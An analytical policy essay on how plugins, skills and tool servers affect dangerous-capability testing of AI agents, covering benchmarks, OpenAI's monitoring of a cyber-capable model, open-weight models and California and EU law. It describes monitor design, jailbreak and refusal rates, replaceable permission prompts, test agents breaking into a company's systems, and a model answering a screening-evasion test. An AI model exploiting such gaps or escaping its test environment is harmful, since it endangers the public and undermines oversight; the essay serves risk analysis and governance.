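Simple scaffolds now do well too. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a scaffold that has little more than a command line and solves about 74 per cent of the same problems. It also describes a system that started from a similarly bare scaffold and improved it automatically, reaching 71.9 per cent. Long-term memory contributed 5.6 percentage points of the improvement and tools 3.3, but the new system prompt on its own made results worse.

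But coding may be a poor guide to biology. Reid and colleagues point out that a program can check code quickly, which makes it easier to train models to write code and use the relevant tools. In biology, it may take days to notice that a laboratory procedure has failed.

### What SkillsBench measured

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills on a much wider range of professional work. They received 400 proposed tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87, in eight fields. Most would take a human specialist one to four hours without AI, and 28 would take longer. Each task has instructions written by a person, an isolated environment containing the necessary data, and a program that checks the result.

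The skills could contain expertise for a class of problems, but not the answer to a particular task. The instructions never mentioned the skills, so agents had to find and open them on their own.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several from Chinese developers. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with the skills chosen for that task, for a total of 9,396 runs.

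Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. Every combination of model and scaffold improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands scaffold had the highest pass rate with skills, at 67.3 per cent. GLM 5.1 gained the most, rising from 32.7 to 58.4 per cent, which put it ahead of GPT-5.5 without skills. Pass rates also depended on the scaffold. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2 per cent of the time in Claude Code and 53.1 per cent in OpenHands.

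| Field | Gain in points | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
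| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think skills help most where models saw few specialised procedures in training. That would explain the large gain in natural science and the small one in software engineering. But there were only 14 tasks in natural science and seven in cybersecurity, so a few unusual tasks could change the averages a lot.

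Skills improved results on some tasks far more than in any field as a whole. On the ten tasks that benefited most, the average gain was 67 points. On one intrusion-detection task, agents never succeeded without skills but succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time with them. Cases like this are more important for a danger threshold than the overall average, because a developer testing without the right skill would have concluded that the models couldn't do the task.

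Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. The researchers read the runs and found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily complicated procedure, replaced a better approach that the model would otherwise have used, or relied on software that the agent couldn't debug. The largest drop was 7.4 points, a net loss of only four successes in 54 runs, so some of the 13 may be due to chance. Tasks with four or more skills gained only 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer, and very long documentation added almost nothing.

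In another condition, agents in three of the combinations wrote their own skills before starting. Their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills, while skills written by people raised the same combinations' rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. This suggests that good skills give a model new knowledge as well as reminding it of what it knows. The evidence is imperfect because agents sometimes failed to find the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task.

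The average gain probably overstates what a typical skill adds, because the researchers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also didn't compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length. The benchmark also keeps changing. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), only 79 of the 87 tasks in version 1.1 were in an earlier set of 86, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

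Dong, Wei and colleagues (*SkillBuffBench*, 2026) add that hand-picked skills give an upper bound for ordinary use, since an agent normally has to choose from a library of mostly irrelevant ones. They plan to compare the two conditions on research tasks in biology and materials science, but have no results yet. Hand-picked skills are more realistic for misuse, because someone who wants a dangerous ability will look for a skill that provides it.

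### Experiments in cybersecurity and biology

General-purpose tools are fairly easy to replace in cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that agents solving hacking puzzles performed only slightly worse without tools such as Python and the command line, because they found other ways to do the same things. They processed more text and made more errors, however, and one agent struggled more without the command line. A broader set of tools also seemed to improve performance.

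It is getting harder to measure what a better hacking tool would add to the strongest models. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so no tool can raise its score there.

In biology, *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 30 protein-modification tasks with potential for misuse, first without tools and then with six specialist programs that the models could consult over up to four rounds. The researchers scored the answers by looking up existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything.

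Scores are given in standard deviations above the average measured variant. With specialist tools, the models' average score rose from 0.359 to 0.475, and the share of their answers in the highest-risk tenth rose from 21.4 to 23.5 per cent. The models could therefore do most of what the test measured without the tools, which added a modest amount.

Even that gain may not come entirely from the tools, because the models also had more chances to revise their answers. A run with the extra rounds but no tools gave results too noisy to separate the two effects. But many of the models were set to low reasoning effort, and might have used the tools better with more time to think. Weaker models tended to gain more, though a model that does badly by chance tends to improve on its next attempt anyway. Tools that measured the wrong property made some models do worse.

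*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a longer, eight-step workflow that required them to use or interpret specialist protein models. Seven of the 15 language models refused every task. The researchers ran each step ten times, supplying the correct answers from earlier steps where necessary, and estimated success on the whole workflow by multiplying the success rates for the steps.

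Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two best models, succeeded every time on four steps and between 30 and 60 per cent of the time on the other four. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 3 per cent for the whole workflow. The model chose suitable tools reliably but was less reliable at the biological judgement needed to use them well. Newer models may do better. The study didn't test models without the specialist tools, so it can't show how much the tools added.

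A laboratory interface might mainly give an agent physical access, since agents can already write much of the necessary code. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every agent tested beat the median expert on three biology tasks, including programming laboratory robots.

Computer work is only part of the problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The evidence for laboratory tasks is mixed, but CRISPR-GPT, a system that combines language-model agents with specialist tools, has helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

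### Small improvements over ten steps

A modest improvement at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long task. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and the outcome of one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another, the chance of completing the task is the success rate per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate per step | All ten steps succeed | All ten succeed, with one retry allowed at each step |
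|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 98% |

If a developer's test tools gave a model a success rate of 0.90 per step on a ten-step task, the developer would measure a success rate of 35 per cent for the whole task. If a later extension raised the rate per step to 0.95, a user would see the model complete the task 60 per cent of the time. The developer's result would be accurate for the tools it used, but would understate what the model could do with the extension.

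The last column applies only if the agent notices each failure and can try again. A tool that only checks results could therefore help more than one that makes each first attempt slightly better. Retrying a calculation takes few resources, but a failed laboratory step can use up scarce materials.

An extension can also matter by fixing a single step. If a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time on each of nine steps but only 10 per cent of the time on the tenth, it completes the whole task about 4 per cent of the time. Raising the tenth step to 90 per cent brings the total to 35 per cent. If the tenth step is impossible without a specialist tool, a developer who lacks that tool will see the model fail every time, however good it is at the other nine.

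The calculation makes such jumps look easier than they are. Raising the success rate from 0.90 to 0.95 at every step means halving the failure rate, which is a lot to expect from one plugin. In practice, failures at different steps also tend to share causes, and a tool that improves the computer work may leave the hardest physical step unchanged.

### Strong tests, safety margins and retesting

Developers already have a response to this problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes testing with as much elicitation as a realistic adversary could manage, including scaffolds and versions of the model that rarely refuse. It also suggests leaving "buffer room" for better elicitation techniques, treating results as valid for a limited time, and deciding in advance when to reassess.

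The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes giving agents direct access to hacking tools to find the upper limit of what they can do. Developers have no common standard for this, which makes their results hard to compare. The Forum recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence, so a decision need not depend on a single test with a poor tool.

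Recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, show some of what this involves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its descriptions of three exploratory tests that come close to the kinds of ability an extension might supply:

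- EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can develop new computational methods for biology. A model that can build its own specialist tool has less to gain from a plugin that contains one.
- A test by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own.
- Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments.

These tests are sensible, but they don't fully replace testing with the real extensions. The laboratory is simulated, and the unpublished results are used to grade the model's answers, whereas the model could consult a private dataset.

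Outside testers also evaluate models before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability. It received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. On that schedule, testers can only include tools they already have or can set up quickly.

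Applying safeguards early can provide a safety margin. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model had already passed the lower biological threshold, for known weapons, so no extension can carry it past that one. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold, for novel weapons. A powerful new extension could still carry the model past this higher threshold.

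The "wider safety margin" for cybersecurity in the same system card refers to how much the classifiers block, not to the distance between a test result and a threshold. A margin between result and threshold would have to be large to cover the ten-step example, because the developer would need to treat a measured 35 per cent as if it were 60.

Frequent releases make retesting more useful. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and the one for GPT-6.2 less than eleven weeks later, which gave it an early chance to add new tools to its tests. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reported separate capability tests and trust-based access for a model specialised in the life sciences. OpenAI made that model and knew it needed testing, but it may not know when another company's plugin does.

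### Which extensions the tests can cover

The developers' reply is convincing for general-purpose tools. Developers can test a model with browsers, command lines, memory and planning software, and the evidence from coding suggests that the choice of scaffold matters less than it once did. A marketplace that checked every such extension for catastrophic capability would mostly repeat work that the developer can do better. The reply also holds for well-known specialist software, which a developer can install and test as Wang and colleagues and Cai and colleagues did.

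Developers' tests provide much weaker assurance for tools that are new or proprietary. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with tools released later. A safety margin can allow for a slightly better version of a familiar tool, but it can't reliably allow for a tool that lets the model do a step it couldn't do before. Retesting helps only if the developer learns that the tool exists and can get access to it. Developers also concentrate on their newest models, while users may connect the new tool to an older one.

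The Forum also cautions that tests usually examine one model at a time and can miss what several models can do together. A language model connected to a specialist biological model is one such combination.

One advantage of proprietary tools over skills on a public marketplace is that their owners can check who their customers are and record how they use the tools. A company with a valuable biological database may already do both for commercial reasons. Whether that is enough to prevent misuse depends on how carefully the company checks its customers and whether it recognises suspicious use.

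The protein-design server from the earlier examples would be hard to assess if the company had trained its software on years of unpublished laboratory results. To measure what the server adds, a model developer would need suitable tasks, biologists to interpret the test results and a reason to test this server over thousands of others.

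## OpenAI's Astra and open-weight models: how far control at the model reaches

The protein-design server would be hard to assess before people use it. But a company that hosts a model on its own computers can watch how people use the model and step in, whatever extensions they have connected. OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 is a good test of this approach, because Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical.

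### How OpenAI handled Astra

In an accident that didn't involve Astra, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, which is roughly the ability to attack many well-defended systems without human help. The company had only a few days of test results and some expert assessments, but it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

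On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained how the monitoring worked. Detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted ten days later.

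By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. The evidence included tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. That version lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

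Results from outside OpenAI were more mixed. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI could probably have defended a lower rating on that evidence, so the Critical rating looks cautious.

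OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to verified defenders.

### What a host can do that a directory can't

In the browser and operating-system tests, Astra used tools that security professionals use every day. It worked in OpenAI's standard coding agent, with web access, source code, debuggers and disassemblers, which turn a finished program back into readable instructions. A directory that rejected every debugging extension would inconvenience many programmers and prevent little misuse, because an agent with a command line can usually install a debugger itself. The dangerous ability was in the model, so it made sense to control it there.

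OpenAI's safeguards run on Astra whether the user has a debugger from the plugin directory, one from GitHub or none. They may not work equally well in each case, since loading a skill made models less likely to refuse in *HarmfulSkillBench*. OpenAI has tested for this to some extent by running Astra on difficult conversations with plugins connected, and found it better at recognising harmful requests and avoiding harmful actions.

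A host can also see a request together with what the tool returns, because both pass through the model. Suppose a user of the protein-design server asks for a detergent enzyme, then over a long conversation requests changes that make sense only for a toxin. Unlike a directory reviewer, OpenAI can check the conversation as it happens. A fast classifier picks out material related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model blocks the response if it judges it too dangerous. For some higher-risk uses, another detector monitors Astra's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through for a second check.

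The biggest advantage is that a host can treat users differently. In its standard configuration, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, code that demonstrates a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue, the setting for verified defenders, it completed 92 per cent. On red-teaming tasks, or mock attacks that the target has authorised, the rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Daybreak Blue doesn't unlock everything. On a separate test covering a wider range of cybersecurity requests, Astra still fully completed only 3.5 per cent.

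So the same model can help a verified defender a great deal while giving almost no help to a stranger who wants an exploit. OpenAI has a similar programme in biology, which gives vetted organisations more help with research that could also be misused.

A host can respond to a suspicious account in stages. OpenAI may monitor it more closely, switch it to stricter refusals, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or ban it. A directory can remove the protein-design server, but that penalises the biotechnology company and its honest customers for what one person did.

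Judging biological danger also takes knowledge that companies have good reason not to spread. OpenAI tests its biological safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It has shown them to selected outsiders but won't publish them, because they could help someone build a weapon. To prepare for models that might reach Critical in biology, it is developing four more scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts. ClawHub could hardly recruit a group like that to check skills, and giving the scenarios to every marketplace would risk leaking them.

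### What a host can't see, and what it gets wrong

A host sees only what passes through its own model. If a user copies a protein sequence into another program and continues there, OpenAI can't see the rest of the work. OpenAI's threat model for Astra already includes people who combine individually acceptable steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", and the company has widened the context its monitors use for high-risk users. But those monitors don't cover conversations with another company's model. Someone could use one provider for design work and another for laboratory problems, and each provider would see only part of the project.

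This is a weakness because OpenAI's biological safeguards rely partly on the expectation that an attacker will need repeated, tailored help over many steps. For that reason, the company is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer. Dividing the work among providers can hide a pattern of requests, though not a request that is alarming in itself. If one provider closes the account, the others may never find out.

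The directory is no better placed to spot this, since it doesn't receive any of the requests. The company that runs the protein-design server is better placed, because it receives every query customers send, whichever model wrote it.

Safeguards also fail sometimes. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a fixed set of cybersecurity prompts written to get round refusals, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The risk in practice is lower, because the test measured Astra without the classifiers and other outer layers, and repeated attempts draw attention to an account. Four outside companies tried to break the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. In its own searches, OpenAI found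 some new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and it added protections against them.

SecureBio found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered only 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 99 per cent for Sol.

False alarms are also a problem. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits will block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. OpenAI also warned that its checks could interrupt long-running tasks or work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

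A separate monitor checks for harmful actions by Astra that the user never requested. It runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For some requests to OpenAI's API, the monitor can't link the steps into one sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

A directory check would catch very little of the hacking that these safeguards miss, because Astra needs only common tools for it. The check might catch more misuse that involves a new laboratory tool, which the host's monitors may not flag as dangerous.

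### Open-weight models and a delay of a few months

Most of these controls no longer apply when people run a model themselves. Before releasing an open-weight model, the developer can still test it and train it to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, users can modify it, and no company sees their requests or can close their accounts.

Some open-weight models have weak refusals to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive cybersecurity tasks and on biology tasks with potential for misuse, and that the model refused none of them.

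Control at the model is therefore partly a matter of time, since it can hold back an ability only until an open-weight model has it too. Estimates of this delay vary with the method:

- For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an October estimate of six to seven months.
- The UK AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.
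- For overall ability, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months since January 2026, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

If the cybersecurity estimates hold, an open-weight model with abilities like Astra's could appear between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because the gap on ordinary tests may differ from the gap on the hardest attacks, which led to Astra's Critical rating. Still, planning on much more time would be unwise.

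Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this progress undermines the case for restricting Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. That goes a bit too far, because even a few months of restricted access can let verified defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable.

They need to get the fixes to users quickly, though. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Those attacks started from known flaws, so they were easier than what Astra did, but they show how a published fix can help an attacker.

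The delay is probably less valuable in biology. A software company can patch a flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine or treatment may take far longer.

### DeepSeek's planned plugin store

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, plans to open a plugin store for its agent software, DeepSeek Harness. The software is open source, and every part of it is a plugin that users can replace, including the tools, the sandbox and the model. According to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), a Chinese commentary, permission prompts are a plugin too. A user can therefore replace the step at which the host would normally ask for permission. Users can connect models from DeepSeek, Anthropic or OpenAI, or one they run themselves.

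Harness first came out on 13 August. By 4 November, it had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 third-party plugins, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026). About 60 per cent of active users had made or installed at least one plugin. The user total counts only people who run the model through DeepSeek's official service. For them, DeepSeek is a host like OpenAI and could monitor for misuse. The figures don't show how many others run an open-weight model on their own machines.

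The push for an official store seems to be mostly about convenience. 快科技 reported in *DeepSeek Harness插件系统被吐槽 负责人承诺升级* (2026) that developers had complained that new versions of Harness broke their plugins, and that the project's head, Cui Tianyi, replied that an official store was coming. DeepSeek has also promised better plugin security, but its announced plans don't mention dangerous capabilities.

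DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* bans using Harness for cyberattacks, or for chemical or biological attacks, "in any manner". But this is a rule for users, and DeepSeek asks people to report violations by email. Harness can save sessions on the user's computer and doesn't send usage data to DeepSeek by default, so DeepSeek would have little chance of noticing a violation by someone with a local model. The policy also advises users to install only plugins that "come from trusted sources and have been reviewed", without specifying who should review them.

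### Whether the store is the last checkpoint

Suppose the biotechnology company lists its protein-design server in DeepSeek's store, and three people connect to it through Harness. The first uses Claude, so Anthropic's safeguards apply. The second uses DeepSeek's official service, where DeepSeek could monitor the conversation. The third runs an open-weight model at home and has removed its refusals. All three see the same listing, but only the third has no safeguards left at the model layer.

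For that third user, the store is the last checkpoint run by an AI company, but other checkpoints remain. The biotechnology company receives the queries and can refuse to serve a customer. Anyone who wants to make the protein will probably also need to order DNA, and many suppliers screen their orders.

That screening may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI reports that, on a test of evading screening, a version of Astra without biological safeguards gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks. SecureBio's experts questioned how efficient and reliable the method would be.

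A skill with a protocol for growing a pathogen is different, because no company operates it after someone has downloaded it. If the user's model doesn't refuse harmful requests, the store could be the last checkpoint before the agent reads the skill. But this user can get the skill from somewhere else, and Harness makes that easy. DeepSeek's site links to community plugins on GitHub, and 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026) describes an experimental feature that lets users add third-party plugin indexes and install from them inside the program.

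The reply is mostly right about skills. Rejecting the pathogen skill might keep it from a novice who looks only in the official store, and novices matter because OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about helping them. But an agent with web access can search GitHub for the user, so even a novice might not be delayed for long.

The reply is weaker for a remote server. A user can enter its address without going through the store, but can't copy the software or unpublished data behind it. The biotechnology company decides whom to serve. The store has no influence over this user, but it may have some over the company, which may want access to the store's users badly enough to accept conditions such as checking who its customers are. Those checks could also cover people who find the server elsewhere, including those who run open-weight models.

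The store's influence over a company depends on how many customers the company expects to find there. An operator that doesn't want to check anyone can skip the store and publish its server's address on GitHub.

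## California and the European Union: who must answer for which harm

California's law on frontier AI and the EU's rules for the most advanced models both place the duty to prevent catastrophes on the companies that develop models. Neither requires a plugin store to make the operator of a protein-design server check its customers, though a store could do so. A store's own duties come mostly from laws on privacy, illegal content, product safety and consumer protection.

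### What California counts as catastrophic

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

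- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The cyberattack item might not cover an attack in which a criminal supervises the model at every stage, however much damage the attack does. The weapons item has no condition about human supervision.

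SB 53 has two exclusions that matter for extensions. It leaves out risks from information that anyone can get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. So once someone has published a pathogen protocol as a skill, a model that merely repeats it may fall outside the definition. SB 53 also leaves out harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. An agent that uses a protein-design server is such a combination, so whether SB 53 covers the harm depends largely on whether the model or the server did the difficult work.

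### Who has duties under SB 53

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including its intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer |
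| Report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and do not punish safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a framework covering capability thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
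| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model, and send the state summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |

California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, and nobody else can sue for them.

SB 53 does not cover a company that only lists extensions, because listing them involves no training. Salesforce's revenue is far above $500 million, but that matters only if the company also trains a model above the computing threshold. It is less clear whether the law covers companies that heavily modify someone else's model, since later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total.

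OpenAI and Anthropic have these duties under SB 53 because they train models, and running a directory gives them no further duties. The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could count a powerful new extension as such a change, but the law doesn't require it to.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill also lost liability provisions.

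### Changes in the United States since then

New York and Illinois now have similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes California's approach as trusting developers to manage risks while giving government the means to check their claims. In September 2026, California passed one law creating a voluntary system of government-approved auditors and another creating a register of AI auditors that starts in 2029. The checking is still weak because, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked state agencies for recommendations by mid-November on mandatory verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting.

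Congress could override much of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. A federal duty of care could matter more to victims than anything in SB 53, depending on which companies it covered.

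### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Such risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

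The Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign, explains in detail how to do this. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Companies that don't sign may comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

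The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

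Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules could apply to some extensions that contain AI, depending on their purpose.

### Tools, scaffolds and information from other companies

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to covering extensions than SB 53 does. It applies only to model providers, but it expects them to consider other software that someone may foreseeably integrate the model into. It treats access to tools as a possible source of systemic risk, and it names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss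 of human control; and harmful manipulation.

Signatories must test a model with scaffolds and tools at least as good as those a relevant attacker would have. The tests must also match how signatories expect people to use the model, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". This covers integrations planned for the model and those already used with similar models, if the signatory knows about them. OpenAI knows what is in its own plugin directory, so it would have trouble arguing that a laboratory plugin there was unforeseeable. It could more easily argue this about a server that a user found on GitHub.

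After release, a signatory must still update its safety report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give "access to additional tools" as an example of what could undermine that case. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish a new assessment before the change reaches the market. The chapter's glossary counts versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, which supports treating a major new plugin as such a change. Most plugins, such as a better calendar tool, would still need no new assessment because they don't affect the case for biological safety.

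The chapter has much less about getting information from the companies that build on a model. Signatories have to tell these companies, users and others how to report serious incidents. Signatories must also monitor their own products that use the model, and might watch software repositories and public forums. But the chapter binds only the model providers that sign it, so a marketplace that notices a worrying new server has no duty under it to tell OpenAI or Anthropic.

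### Laws on a directory's ordinary risks

Several other laws apply to directories more directly, though lawmakers wrote most of them without agents in mind.

| Law | What it deals with | How far it reaches an extension directory |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Handling of personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover | Applies to user and developer data that the directory handles. Its responsibility for what an extension does with data is less certain |
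| Digital Services Act (EU) | Illegal content on services that host other people's material | Probably applies to most public directories with users in the EU. Some duties exempt small companies |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Security of software and connected products | Mainly covers manufacturers. A directory might count as a distributor, and a plain-text skill may not count as software |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Compensation for people whom defective products injure | Covers software. A directory may be liable if consumers reasonably think the product is its own and it doesn't identify the company responsible |
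| Consumer law (EU and US) | Misleading or unfair commercial practices | Applies to a directory's own claims, such as a badge that exaggerates how carefully someone checked an extension |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Access to, deletion of and security of personal data | Applies to businesses above certain sizes |

The Digital Services Act is the law most relevant to vetting. It requires a directory to provide a way to report illegal content, and it protects the directory from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it does know. The directory has no general duty to search for illegal material, but it must tell the police if it learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Dangerous content can be legal, though. A protocol for growing a pathogen may be lawful to publish, and protein-design software almost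 certainly is.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess risks to public security and public health. A directory inside a popular chatbot might be covered, depending on whether the Commission designates the service and which parts the designation includes. This duty is the most plausible existing way that EU law could require a platform to consider catastrophic misuse of extensions.

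In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from lawsuits over what other people publish on them. The law is much less settled on whether Section 230 protects a directory of extensions when one of them does something, such as sending a file or designing a protein.

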